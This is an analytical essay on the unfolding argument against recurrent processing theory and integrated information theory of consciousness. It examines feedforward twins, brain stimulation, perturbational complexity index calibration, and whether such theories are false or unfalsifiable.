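Some experiments act on the brain directly. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil outside the head to send a magnetic pulse into the cortex. Surgeons also sometimes implant electrodes that deliver current. Doerig and colleagues treat both as inputs, in addition to those that arrive through the senses.

A small loop from Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, makes it possible to check this. It stores two values, x and y, and its output is x. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes the old x XOR the input. The twin has a separate x and y for each step. Suppose that both values start at 0, the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, and the experimenter interferes with y:

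| Interference | Loop's output, steps 0 to 4 | Twin's output, steps 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Set y to 1 at step 2 only | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Hold the loop's y at 1 from step 2 on; hold only the step-2 copy in the twin | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Hold the loop's y at 1 from step 2 on; hold the copies for steps 2, 3 and 4 in the twin | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

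A brief pulse to one unit corresponds to a brief pulse to one copy of that unit, and lasting interference corresponds to interference with a series of copies.

The general case works the same way. Let p(t) list the stimulation each unit receives at step t. The rule becomes x(t) = f(x(t−1), u(t), p(t)), which computes the new state from the old state and some inputs as before, so the proof by induction still holds. Even an experimenter who can stimulate every unit won't tell the systems apart by their outputs, provided that each pulse reaches the right copy.

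That proviso is demanding, because the builder must know every stimulation site in advance and route each pulse to the copy that is active at the time. A coil over a fixed spot on an actual twin would stimulate whatever units lay there, and the results would differ from the brain's.

Usher and colleagues propose using TMS to disrupt recurrent processing in one brain area, then checking whether they or volunteers notice a change in experience. The experiment's input is the pulse and its output is the report. A feedforward twin wired to respond to the pulse in the same way would report the same change, although it has no loop to disrupt. Usher and colleagues intend the test only for humans, in whom it could show that loops matter for what people report.

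Researchers also use a magnetic pulse to measure the perturbational complexity index, but in that case they record the electrical response at the scalp. That response is brain activity, so it falls under the exception in P3 and the twin needn't reproduce it.

Doerig and colleagues also apply P2 to part of a brain. They imagine surgeons replacing the brain's sound-processing system with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes. The rest of the brain receives the same input as before, so the person still describes the sound of rain in the same way. This works only if the system has clear boundaries. If it doesn't, they propose unfolding the whole brain instead.

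They don't mention another difficulty. The implant has no loops inside it, but it exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so loops still run through it. RPT and IIT might therefore allow that the person still hears. Neither theory could allow this if the whole brain were unfolded, because no loops would remain.

### Indicators that need no report

Reporting an experience takes attention, memory and movement, so the brain activity behind the report can obscure the activity behind the experience. Some researchers therefore use indicators that don't require a report. In a rivalry experiment with stripes drifting left in one eye and right in the other, a person's eyes make small tracking movements in the direction the person currently sees. Researchers first record these movements together with button presses to check that the two agree. They can then stop using the button and infer what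 the person sees from the eye movements alone.

Critics of the unfolding argument, including Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, offered such methods as evidence that goes beyond report. According to Usher and colleagues, Herzog and colleagues answered that researchers still associate the experience with a public measurement. Doerig and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2019 by counting as outputs any measurements known to correlate reliably with reports. Eye movements fit that description, and because they are movements of the body, the twin makes them too. The same check against button presses would therefore succeed in the twin.

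The phrase covers more than eye movements, though. The late activity in V1 correlates with whether a monkey detects the figure, and the perturbational complexity index correlates with whether people later report having been conscious. If correlating reliably with reports is enough, these brain signals also qualify, but a twin would match them only by accident. To keep the results the same for both systems, Doerig and colleagues must exclude signals from inside the head, even those that researchers have checked against reports, and they do this through P4.

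### Sleep, anaesthesia and silence

According to Doerig and colleagues, a feedforward brain would show the same signs of waking and sleeping as a human one. The dose of an anaesthetic can be another input to the input-output function, one that changes how the units respond. Gas wouldn't affect a feedforward twin made of transistors, so the builder has to add a sensor for the dose. Sleep needs no extra input because it depends on the brain's own state, which the twin's copies of the units carry forward.

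A sleeper gives hardly any outputs, but the input-output function covers every sequence of inputs, including those in which someone wakes the sleeper at three in the morning and asks about dreams. A person who would describe a dream and a person who would say "nothing" therefore have different functions, even if both sleep undisturbed until seven and their records for the night look the same. The dreamer's twin has the same function as the dreamer, so it would also describe the dream when woken.

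Some patients are conscious but can't show it because brain damage has cut the route from experience to movement. Suppose that one such patient and another who is permanently unconscious never move, whatever anyone does. Their input-output functions are identical, since no input produces a response. Doctors would still measure the patients' brains to judge whether each is conscious, using signs that researchers have tested on people who can report their experiences. Most people would accept that the two patients differ in consciousness despite having the same input-output function, and the evidence for that difference comes from the kind of measurement that P3 sets aside.

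A defender of the unfolding argument can reply that those signs were validated against other people's reports. That is true, and it explains why doctors trust them in a human patient. The dispute over P4 is partly about whether it also justifies applying them to a feedforward twin.

### What the exception in P3 leaves open

P3 needs its parenthesis to be true, because a wiring diagram is enough to tell a looped network from its feedforward twin. The premise then amounts to little more than the claim that measuring only inputs and outputs can't distinguish systems with the same inputs and outputs.

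Even this needs to be restricted to experiments about consciousness. If the parity twin for a hundred inputs comes from unrolling, it has at least a hundred times as many units as the loop, so weighing the two could distinguish them. Weight is not an output, and it's a stretch to call it an internal working. Nobody thinks it is evidence of experience either, so P3 survives with this restriction. But P3 doesn't specify which measurements are about consciousness.

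P1 doesn't rule out internal measurements, because a brain measurement that researchers have calibrated against reports is also "based on subjective reports", as P1 requires. Herzog and colleagues include brain activity in their list of ways to measure experience. P1 and P3 together establish that a brain and its twin agree in all their behavior. The claim that they agree in all the evidence also requires ruling out internal measurements, and only P4 does this.

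### Differences in mechanism

An experimenter can find differences between a brain and its twin by going beyond ordinary trials, for example by running them past the twin's time horizon or by damaging them. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* adds that an unfolded network diverges from the original under intervention and couldn't repair itself. Repair is a change in connections, and a twin can include such changes in its state, but only if its builder allowed for that kind of injury.

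The response to damage is weak evidence about consciousness before the damage. Most people's speech depends mainly on the left side of the brain, while a minority rely more on the right. The same stroke can take away one person's speech and spare another's, yet nobody infers that only one of them was conscious the day before. The comparison is limited because both brains contain many feedback loops. Still, a defender of RPT or IIT needs some further reason to think that the twin's different response to injury is a sign that it lacks experience.

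The difference that matters to those theories is visible inside the two systems. As in the parity example, an electrode on one unit of the loop records, over successive steps, the values that the twin holds in separate copies of that unit.

Kanai and Ma explain the difference using two definitions of when two states of a system are the same. Under the first, two states are the same if every possible sequence of later inputs would produce the same outputs from both. By that standard, the loop, its twin and a table listing all the answers have the same structure, although for the twin this holds only up to the horizon. The second definition also requires the states to respond alike when someone interferes with the parts or reads their values, which gives the loop and the twin different structures.

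The richer definition doesn't determine which system is conscious. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a component that persists over time, like the unit y in their loop, matters for experience. A defender of RPT will say it does and cite the monkeys whose late V1 activity disappeared under anaesthesia. Under P4, that evidence counts only if something other than brain activity has first shown which animals were conscious.

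## Whether brain measurements may count as evidence

In the masking experiments, the monkeys had to detect the figure, so their responses showed which of them saw it, independently of their brain activity. P4 permits that use of the V1 recordings, but what it forbids is less clear. Doerig and colleagues write that researchers cannot use measures of brain activity as "a-priori indicators of consciousness", because they are trying to find out how the brain produces consciousness. Whether the unfolding argument succeeds depends on how much this rules out.

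### Why a brain signal needs reports first

Lamme's group could not have told from the V1 recordings alone that the late figure-ground signal, rather than the neurons' first response, was the sign of seeing. They chose the late signal because it vanished when the monkeys missed the figure.

Strong brain activity does not by itself show that a person had an experience. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* notes that a stimulus can evoke substantial brain activity on trials that people rate as "no experience". To find out which features of the activity accompany experience, a researcher needs a separate sign of experience. Kleiner and Hoel give the example of a theory that predicts, from brain dynamics alone, that a subject is seeing a cat. Without a report or some other outside information, nobody can tell whether the subject was seeing a dog.

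Even eye movements can replace reports in rivalry experiments only after researchers have calibrated them against button presses. Without such calibration, a test is circular. Normally a theory's prediction and the researcher's inference about what a subject experiences come from different data, so they can disagree. For example, RPT would fail a test if a subject's loops were active while the subject reported seeing nothing. But if the researcher counts subjects as seeing the arrow only when they report it and their loops are active, the prediction and the inference will agree that a feedforward twin has no experience. They would agree about every feedforward system, whatever it did, so the agreement is no evidence for RPT.

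Anyone who favors a particular structure could do the same. Doerig and colleagues point out that different practical measures of Φ give very different results, so advocates of each could use it to confirm their own version of the theory.

### Three things P4 could mean

The case for calibration supports a modest claim, that brain data cannot be the first indicator of consciousness. Readers can also take P4 to mean that brain data may not enter a test of a theory at all, or that they may enter but can never overrule what a subject reports. The three claims have different consequences:

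| What P4 could mean | Effect on ordinary brain research | What a defender of RPT or IIT can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Brain data cannot be the first indicator | None, as long as researchers start from reports | Match loops with reports in humans, then cite the missing loops as evidence that the twin is unconscious |
| Brain data cannot enter a test | Researchers cannot test any theory against recordings | Nothing |
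| Brain data cannot overrule reports | Researchers must accept what subjects report, even if a well-tested brain measure disagrees | Nothing, because the twin reports experiences |

The wording of P4 and the reason Doerig and colleagues give for it both support the modest claim. Usher and colleagues read P4 this way too. On their account, the unfolding argument allows brain measurements only at a second stage, after researchers have used behavior to establish when consciousness is present.

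The modest claim isn't enough for the argument, though. A defender of RPT can accept it and still conclude that the twin's report of seeing the arrow is false. The defender could collect reports from thousands of people and find that loops are active whenever people report seeing something. Loops would then be an indicator validated against reports, and the twin has none. To block this step, Doerig and colleagues need the claim that brain data cannot overrule reports, at least for a system as unusual as the twin.

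Johannes Kleiner argued in 2020 that the premise that brain measurements cannot be used in a test is unwarranted, and that the unfolding argument fails without it. P2 and P3 guarantee only that the two systems agree in their behavior. If recordings may also count as evidence, the data from the brain and the data from the twin differ, and Doerig and colleagues can no longer call the systems "empirically indistinguishable".

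The objection is plainly right about that claim, since scientists routinely test theories of consciousness against recordings. IIT predicts, for example, that changing the connections within the conscious part of the brain should change experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Albantakis notes that researchers can test this in people. They can derive the prediction from brain data and check it against the person's report without assuming that IIT is true.

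But Doerig and colleagues can give up the claim that Kleiner attacks. Herzog and colleagues, whose group overlaps with theirs, list brain activity among the ways to measure experience. Doerig and colleagues can allow brain recordings in the test and still deny that a recording may overturn the twin's report. So Kleiner's objection shows that P4 cannot be a general ban on brain data, but it leaves open whether a narrower rule would work.

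### When a brain measure can correct a report

The claim that brain data never overrule reports is too strong as a general rule, because people forget, misunderstand instructions and press the wrong button. Usher and colleagues mention the polygraph, which investigators use to check whether someone's statements are true.

A brain signal can turn out to be more accurate than the reports that researchers used to calibrate it. Suppose a button press and an eye movement each match what the person saw on 90% of trials, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of trials. Suppose also that a brain signal agrees with each of them on 90% of trials. A researcher who knows only these three rates of agreement can work out how accurate each indicator is.

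For each indicator, let q be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect indicator has a q of 1 and a coin flip has a q of 0. If errors are independent and equally common in both directions, then for any two indicators

2 × agreement − 1 = q₁ × q₂

The rates of agreement therefore give

q(button) × q(eyes) = 0.64

q(button) × q(signal) = 0.80

q(eyes) × q(signal) = 0.80

Multiplying the last two equations and dividing by the first gives q(signal)² = 0.80 × 0.80 / 0.64 = 1. If each indicator does better than chance, the signal is always right. When the button press disagrees with the signal, the researcher should believe the signal, even though the evidence for it came entirely from imperfect behavior.

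Lamme's view that people see the second target in the attentional blink, even though they report missing it, needs this kind of support. It would be reasonable to trust the recurrent loops in the brain over the report if another, independent indicator agreed with the loops. With only the loops and the report, either could be misleading.

The calculation doesn't help a defender who wants to reject the twin's reports, because it requires errors to be independent. If the twin is unconscious, then whenever it claims to see something, its button presses, eye movements and spoken descriptions are all wrong together. They agree with one another exactly as they do in a person who does see, so comparing them can't reveal the error. The only evidence against the twin's reports is its missing loops, and whether missing loops matter is the question being tested.

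A brain measure can therefore correct particular reports from the kind of subject researchers calibrated it on, but that calibration alone does not justify using it to discredit all the reports of a different kind of system.

### Starting from one's own experience

Tsuchiya and colleagues reject the idea that reports come first. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument*, a blog post on a draft of their reply, Tsuchiya and colleagues describe Doerig and colleagues' position as methodological behaviorism, the view that psychologists should study only outward behavior. They start from the link between experience and report that each of us knows at first hand. They think researchers comparing a person with a sealed box that behaves like one can fairly use what they know about the inside of the person.

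They also rewrite P3 to say that two systems with the same input-output function are indistinguishable by input-output measurements "except where conscious experience is concerned". In their version, researchers can tell the systems apart by studying how reports relate to measurements and stimulation of the internal mechanisms.

SelfAwarePatterns, whose author is a functionalist, objects that this method still depends on reports, which are outputs. An internal structure can serve as a sign of consciousness only if it matches the structure of a system whose behavior has already convinced us that it is conscious. This is a fair summary of calibration, and it explains why the method cannot settle whether the twin is conscious, since the twin's behavior is just as convincing as a person's.

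In a 2022 reply to their critics, Herzog and colleagues argued that science depends on measurement, so it cannot be founded on experience that shows up in neither reports nor brain activity. They also argued that researchers cannot treat first-person experience as ground truth, because they have to support a theory with data and cannot declare any part of the theory beyond question.

In their reply, Herzog and colleagues also argue that IIT undermines itself. According to IIT, the twin says everything a conscious person says but experiences nothing. They infer that, if IIT is true, consciousness makes no difference to what anyone says, so nobody can trust reports about experience. But Tononi's starting points, such as the unity of experience, come from people's accounts of their own experience, so accepting IIT would mean rejecting the grounds for it.

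A defender of IIT can resist part of this. A recording of someone groaning doesn't show that real groans have nothing to do with pain. Similarly, if an unconscious process makes the twin say "I see red", that doesn't show that experience plays no part in making a person say it. This reply defends human reports as evidence only if the defender already knows whether the speaker is conscious. Each of us may feel certain of being conscious, but a feedforward twin of a consciousness researcher would express the same certainty and write the same paper.

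Signorelli et al. raise a different objection, that behavior, brain activity and function are all surrogates for experience. If so, it is hard to see why behavior should always prevail. The best answer is practical. The report "I see a cat" describes an experience, while a pattern of brain activity is linked to an experience only when somebody matches it with something like a report. This explains why researchers begin with reports, but reports can still be wrong.

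### Combining the evidence

Usher and colleagues want to use behavior, brain activity and first-person experience together. They borrow a model from the philosophers Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea, who compare consciousness with hepatitis. Doctors first recognized the disease by a cluster of symptoms, such as fever and jaundice, and then looked for the cause, which in some patients turned out to be a virus. Researchers could likewise start with a cluster of signs of consciousness, look for the mechanism behind them, and revise the list of signs as they learn more.

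The hepatitis analogy supports using brain measurements as evidence, because a blood test can now detect hepatitis in someone with no symptoms. But the virus also explains the symptoms, and doctors can find patients who have one without the other. To do the same for consciousness, researchers would have to find people who have the functions without the feedback loops, and there are no such people.

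Usher and colleagues use their proposed experiment with magnetic pulses to show that brain data can be used in a test without circularity. The theory predicts that disrupting the loops will change an experience, but it isn't used to interpret volunteers' reports, so those reports could contradict it.

This is a good answer to the charge that any use of brain data is circular, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loops themselves from the effect of the functions they perform. A pulse that stops feedback to V1 also stops V1 from performing whatever function the feedback supports, so a functionalist also expects experience to change. Usher and colleagues anticipate the objection that one should replace the loops with suitably tuned feedforward circuits, not just disrupt them. If the replacement were perfect, a volunteer would report no change. An experimenter who received the circuits would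 also report no change, and could not act on any difference in experience, even by writing it down.

Usher and colleagues also cite Albantakis, who argues that the feedforward twin is probably unconscious because that best fits the evidence from humans. Studies suggest that human consciousness requires recurrence, and the cerebellum, whose wiring is largely feedforward, seems to contribute nothing to it. But the cerebellum is weak evidence because it doesn't do what the twin does, such as recognize faces, describe a dream or answer "not seen" when a mask follows a stimulus too soon. A functionalist would therefore also expect it to lack consciousness.

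Loops and functions occur together in everyone researchers have studied, which makes it hard to test the hypothesis that loops are necessary for consciousness against the hypothesis that the right functions are enough, however a system performs them. If both hypotheses predict that people report seeing the arrow when their visual loops are active and miss it when a mask interrupts the loops, then each result is equally probable on either one. Testing ten thousand more participants would not change the odds between them. The choice then depends on which hypothesis is the simpler or better explanation, and the two sides disagree about that.

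Usher and colleagues come close to admitting this. They cite Block's example of Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek* who functions much as a human does but is made of different materials. Block argues that we have no rational ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he is not. Usher and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to the feedforward robot.

They recommend building and testing theories on humans first. After that, scientists could follow what they call a humility principle and stay silent about systems very different from us. More ambitiously, scientists could extend the human findings by analogy or by inference to the best explanation, and might test the result by implanting copies of such a system's structures in our own brains.

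Accepting the humility principle means giving up more than IIT's advocates usually want to. Oizumi and colleagues make claims about feedforward systems, and so does Albantakis, who accepts that researchers can validate a theory only in healthy adults who report their experiences. Albantakis argues that a list of brain mechanisms found in such adults can't settle whether infants, animals or machines are conscious, because these may support similar experiences in different ways. A theory is then needed to extend the findings, and Albantakis would judge it by its precision, scope, simplicity and coherence as well as its predictions. That is a reasonable way to choose a theory, but the evidence that the feedforward twin is unconscious then comes from the theory's merits as an explanation and not from any measurement of the twin.

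### Calibrating the perturbational complexity index

Doctors already use brain measurements, such as the well-studied perturbational complexity index, to judge consciousness in people who cannot report. The index's formula does not include loops, so its results could in principle contradict RPT or IIT.

After the magnetic pulse, a computer estimates the response at many places in the cortex and successive moments. It enters a 1 in a table where the response clearly exceeds background activity and a 0 elsewhere. It then compresses the table and divides the compressed length by the greatest length possible for a table of that size with the same share of 1s. The result runs from 0 to about 1, and a response that compresses well scores low.

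In 2016, Silvia Casarotto, a neuroscientist at the University of Milan, and colleagues published a calibration of the index using 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate. The conscious cases included people who were awake, and people who could not be questioned at the time but later described dreams from REM sleep or ketamine anaesthesia. The unconscious cases were people in deep sleep or under propofol, xenon or midazolam anaesthesia who reported no experience on waking.

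A cut-off of 0.31 separated the two groups without error. The ketamine cases are especially useful because those people were unresponsive during the measurement but still scored high, consistent with their later reports of experience. The reports of no experience are the weakest part of the calibration, since someone may have had an experience and forgotten it. But if many of the "unconscious" people had really been dreaming, their scores would probably have overlapped with the dreamers' scores.

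The researchers then measured 81 patients who could not communicate. Of these, 38 were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed occasional but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. All but two of them scored above the index's cut-off. The other 43 were in a vegetative state, in which patients wake and sleep but show no sign of awareness, and nine of them also scored above the cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues inferred that these nine may have kept a capacity for consciousness that their behavior did not reveal.

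Chance is unlikely to explain the nine high scores among the 43 vegetative patients. No unconscious person in the calibration scored above the cut-off, but even if 5% of unconscious people do, the probability of nine or more high scores would be about 1 in 4,300 if all 43 patients were unconscious. A more serious worry is that the cut-off may not apply to these patients. The unconscious people in the calibration were asleep or under anaesthesia, and a badly injured brain might give complex responses without supporting experience.

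This use of the index is compatible with the claim that brain data cannot be the first indicator, because the cut-off was based on reports. It is also compatible with the claim that brain data cannot overrule reports, because the nine patients gave none. Only a ban on all brain data would forbid the inference, and that is a good reason to reject such a ban.

The two minimally conscious patients with low scores are closer to the twin's situation, since their behavior suggested awareness and the index suggested otherwise. Casarotto and colleagues reported the index's sensitivity as 94.7% (36 of 38), so they counted these two patients as misses and trusted behavior over the brain measure where the two conflicted.

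### The index and the twin

According to Doerig and colleagues, such measures track consciousness in humans because integrating information is useful to a waking brain. That explanation applies to the vegetative patients, who have human brains, but not to a feedforward twin.

One might hope to measure the twin anyway and see on which side of the cut-off it falls. The answer depends on how the builder arranges the parts. Suppose the pulse reaches only the copy of each unit that is active at the time, and that copies are silent when it is not their turn. The response of three places in the original brain at four moments might look like this:

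| Place | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the builder puts all the copies of place A under one sensor, and does the same for B and C, the sensors record exactly this table. The twin then has the same index as the brain, although it has no loops and its Φ is zero.

If each copy has its own location and sensor, the table has 12 rows instead of three, and no row contains more than one 1. Such a table is mostly predictable, so the index falls. If a response lasts 300 moments and fills half the original table with 1s, the new table has 300 times as many entries, and one in 600 is a 1. The greatest possible compressed length increases about 5.3-fold, but the table contains the same information as before, so with a perfect compression method an index of 0.5 would drop to about 0.09.

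So the same wiring can score well above the cut-off or well below it, depending on where the units sit. An advocate of IIT would call the score of 0.5 a false alarm, because the index is only a stand-in for Φ. Someone who sides with Doerig and colleagues would call the score of 0.09 a miss, because the twin describes its experiences exactly as a person with a score of 0.5 does.

Both sides can read a high score in a vegetative patient as a sign of possible consciousness, even though they explain the link differently. Their explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the twin. The calibration cannot settle this disagreement, because all 150 people in it had brains with many feedback loops.

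## Drawing the conclusion: false or unfalsifiable

If brain measurements cannot settle whether a feedforward twin is conscious, the only evidence left is what the twin says and does, which matches the original up to the horizon. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science.

### From the premises to the dilemma

Take a recurrent network that behaves as people do in the masking experiment. On the strict reading of RPT, a system is conscious if and only if it has active loops, and this holds for every system. The argument then goes:

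1. Evidence about whether a system has an experience consists of its reports, or of measurements that researchers have tied to reports (P1).
2. For the length of the experiment, the network has a feedforward twin that gives the same reports (P2).
3. No experiment on inputs and outputs can tell the two apart (P3).
4. Someone who opens them up will find loops in only one, but may not treat this as evidence that only one is conscious (P4).
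5. So all the admissible evidence about consciousness is the same for the network and its twin.

If a defender of RPT grants that the twin sees the arrow, the theory is false, because it makes a claim about every system and one conscious system without loops would refute it. If the defender denies that the twin sees anything, line 5 applies. Whatever counts as evidence that the original sees the arrow counts equally for the twin, so no result could support or refute the claim that they differ.

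The same steps work for IIT, with "a Φ above zero" in place of "active loops". The reverse half of P2 supports a similar argument that loops are not sufficient. That argument uses a network that has many loops and answers "not seen".

Line 4 depends on the strong and disputed reading of P4, on which brain data can never override the twin's reports. Even if that reading is right, the dilemma is weaker than an ordinary refutation, such as a black swan refuting the claim that all swans are white. Doerig and colleagues describe its two sides in terms of what a theory's defenders accept, but the theory is false only if the twin really is conscious, and by line 5 no experiment can show that it is. The twin only forces the defender to treat two networks differently without evidence.

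### An implant for hearing

Doerig and colleagues also apply the dilemma to their auditory implant, the feedforward device that replaces a person's sound-processing areas without changing anything the person says about sounds. If defenders say the person hears as before, they give up the claim that the loops mattered. If they say the person's hearing has changed, they can't point to any difference in what the person says or does.

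This person's reports are harder to dismiss than those of a completely unfolded brain, because the person has a human past and most of a human brain. If asked whether rain sounds the same as it did last week, the person says yes, because the brain areas that remember last week's rain and compare it with today's receive the same signals as they would have without the surgery. Anyone who thinks the experience of sound has gone must therefore accept that people can lose it without noticing. Something a little like this happens in Anton's syndrome, in which people whose visual cortex is damaged insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture and misdescribe what is in front of them, while the person with the implant makes no such mistakes.

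A defender of RPT can respond that loops still run from the implant through the rest of the brain and back. Doerig and colleagues reply that the example can be scaled down to the smallest part of the brain that is relevant under a given theory. In the figure-ground experiment, that would be the exchange between V1 and the higher visual areas. If one feedforward implant replaced all of those areas, only longer loops would remain, and the defender would have to explain why they are enough.

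The remaining loops don't help IIT. Michel and Lau (2020) point out in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory* that IIT allows different materials to support the same experience, but not different causal structures. So if the old areas belonged to the complex that IIT identifies as conscious, replacing them must change how rain sounds, even though the person says it sounds the same.

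### Two robots

Doerig and colleagues also describe two small robots with the same input-output function, one with a network whose Φ is above zero and the other with a feedforward network. Each reports what it sees. The first robot's reports support IIT, while the second's count against it because that robot's Φ is zero. A defender of IIT can call the second robot's reports empty, but Doerig and colleagues argue that the only reason to believe this is a prior belief in IIT, which makes the reply circular.

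Having several theories makes the problem worse. The looped light detector is minimally conscious under the 2014 version of IIT, but has a φ of zero under the 2026 refinement. Under a strict reading of RPT, it is conscious whenever its feedback is active. We can't determine which verdict is right from the detector's behavior, because it only switches on and off, and a feedforward detector could do the same. Doerig and colleagues think we would end up with a different kind of "consciousness" for each theory and each version of it.

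This is too pessimistic about humans. When two versions of a theory disagree about which people are conscious, reports can help decide between them. Michel and Lau explain that researchers who only want a sign of consciousness can pick whichever measure of integrated information best separates people who are awake or dreaming from people in dreamless sleep or a coma. This doesn't help with the robots, since nobody has an independent way to tell which robots are conscious.

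Even granting P4 in its strong form, the conclusion follows from the four numbered premises only with four more assumptions, which Doerig and colleagues don't list.

### Do the twin's reports count as much as a person's?

Line 5 assumes that the same words are equally good evidence whoever says them. Doerig and colleagues rely on this when they discuss researchers who think that consciousness is not physical but hope to find the brain properties that go with it. These researchers collect people's reports and look for the property that accompanies each kind. Doerig and colleagues argue that this cannot work for causal structure, because infinitely many systems with different structures would give the same reports. But those systems spoil the correlation only if their reports are pooled with people's. If 10,000 people with loops say "seen" and one twin without loops says the same, the correlation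 between loops and saying "seen" is perfect among the people and has one exception when the twin is included.

One reason to keep the twin out of the pool is that its builder designed it to give the same reports as the original. We know in advance that it will report "I see the arrow" whether or not it sees anything, so we learn nothing new from the report.

This reason wouldn't apply to a feedforward system that nobody had copied from a conscious one. In *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)* (2021), the philosopher Matthias Michel imagines a world where feedforward beings have developed general intelligence. If such beings began to talk about pains and colors on their own, what they said would be much harder to explain away.

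Kleiner and Hoel reject the proposal that only human reports should count, because it would mean that the behavior of other animals carries no information about consciousness. Researchers already study octopuses and their relatives to learn about consciousness, although these animals' nervous systems are very different from ours. This is a good argument against giving nonhuman reports no weight, but line 5 requires the twin's reports to have full weight. Someone could give them a little weight and still conclude that the twin is probably unconscious. How much weight they deserve depends on whether the twin resembles us in the way that matters, and the two sides disagree about whether wiring or behavior is what matters.

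### Does the theory cover every system?

The twin can be a counterexample only to a theory that applies to it. Michel and Lau distinguish two versions of IIT, which other writers call weak and strong. According to Empirical IIT, the weak version, measures of integrated information are markers that doctors and researchers can use to tell whether someone is conscious. According to Fundamental IIT, the strong version, consciousness is integrated information, just as water is H₂O.

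A marker can be useful even if it has nothing to do with how consciousness arises. Advocates of global workspace theory once considered the P3b, an electrical brain wave, a neural correlate of consciousness. Researchers have since found that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, but it can still help doctors assess patients.

One can divide RPT in the same way:

| Version | Claim | What it implies about the twin |
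|---|---|---|
| Empirical IIT | Measures of integrated information show whether a person is conscious | Nothing |
| Fundamental IIT | Consciousness is integrated information | It has no experience |
| RPT about people | In human brains, a perception becomes conscious through feedback | Nothing |
| RPT about all systems | A system is conscious if and only if it has active loops | It has no experience |

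The unfolding argument doesn't affect versions of the theories that are only about people. Someone who retreats to these versions can keep every experimental result, because all the experiments were done on brains.

Michel and Lau think the evidence supports only Empirical IIT. Global workspace theory can explain the same evidence if the brain needs a highly complex network to broadcast information widely. Awake people also differ from unconscious people in many abilities, and a measure of integrated information might be tracking those abilities. They say that going from Empirical IIT, the weak version, to the strong one takes "an unscientific leap of faith".

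Advocates of IIT claim more than the weak version. Albantakis holds that a complete theory has to give conditions that are sufficient in any system, however simple. So it is fair to assume that Fundamental IIT covers every system. The same assumption is fair for RPT as Doerig and colleagues read it, with recurrence both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, but not for someone who claims only that feedback makes the difference in human vision.

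### Can a system that nobody has built refute a theory?

Kleiner and Hoel restate the argument in a way that doesn't depend on networks. Suppose the internal data behind a theory's prediction can change while the report behind the experimenter's inference stays the same. One can then replace the system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Replacing a recurrent network with its feedforward twin is one example. The experimenter infers the same experience in both cases, so the inference can agree with at most one of the predictions. If this is possible for every report, either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. If the report instead completely determines the internal data, then unless the theory is already false, no experiment could show a mismatch between prediction and inference, so the theory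 can't be refuted. Kleiner and Hoel therefore blame the way researchers test theories of consciousness, not RPT or IIT in particular.

The proof covers any system that an experimenter could in principle have tested, whether or not it exists. In most of science, imagined cases don't refute anything. Imagining a copper bar that shrinks when heated is no evidence against the claim that copper expands, because we have no reason to think such a bar is possible. But the proof that the twin matches the original already shows what the twin would report, so building it would only confirm this.

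A merely possible counterexample refutes some claims but not others. If water is H₂O, there could not be a sample of water without hydrogen, so showing that such a sample was possible would refute the identity. Fundamental IIT is a claim of the same kind, so a possible conscious system with a Φ of zero would refute it. But a defender of RPT who claims only that all the conscious systems that ever exist have loops can ignore systems that nobody will build.

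The twins that engineers can build are too small to persuade anyone that they are conscious. A feedforward version of the parity loop gives the right answer, but nobody supposes that it sees anything. A twin of a whole person would be much more convincing, but engineers can't build one.

Kleiner and Hoel suggest that a substitution might even be possible within a human brain. For example, a magnetic pulse might change the internal data without changing the report. If a pulse eliminated the late figure-ground signal in V1 and the person still saw the figure as clearly as before, this would be a counterexample to RPT.

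### Does one untestable claim make the whole theory untestable?

Doerig and colleagues conclude that if a defender of IIT says the twin is unconscious and admits that no evidence bears on this, the whole theory is outside science. But a claim about every system implies a claim about human brains, and if that claim is false, so is the general claim.

IIT has already made predictions that tests could show to be false, and one of them failed in the 2025 adversarial test. According to Albantakis, researchers are also testing its prediction that neurons can contribute to an experience while they are not firing, as long as their connections work.

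A failed prediction may not refute the theory, because defenders can blame the assumptions that connect it to the measurements. Conflicting approximations of Φ make this easier, so the theory is hard to test for reasons unrelated to twins.

In their 2022 reply, Herzog and colleagues hold that no experiment based on third-person data, meaning data that others can observe, can test IIT as a theory of consciousness. They allow that it may be a good theory of something else. A simple calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose that someone starts with these probabilities, and that an experiment on people gives the result that the first two theories predicted with certainty:

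| Theory | Probability before | Probability of the result on this theory | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops matter in every system | 30% | 100% | 47% |
| The right functions are enough, and human brains perform them with loops | 30% | 100% | 47% |
| Loops have nothing to do with consciousness | 40% | 10% | 6% |

The experiment supports the theory that loops matter everywhere, although Doerig and colleagues say that it makes no sense to offer experimental evidence for such theories. But the experiment supports the rival functionalist theory equally. More experiments of this kind can bring the probability of each theory close to 50%, but never above it.

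Other scientific theories also have untestable consequences. General relativity describes the inside of black holes, from which nobody could send back a report. Physicists accept the description because the theory succeeds elsewhere, and because a rival that differed from it only inside black holes would look contrived. Functionalism agrees with RPT about people and disagrees with it about twins, but it doesn't look contrived in the same way. RPT's successes in humans therefore give less reason to believe what it implies about twins.

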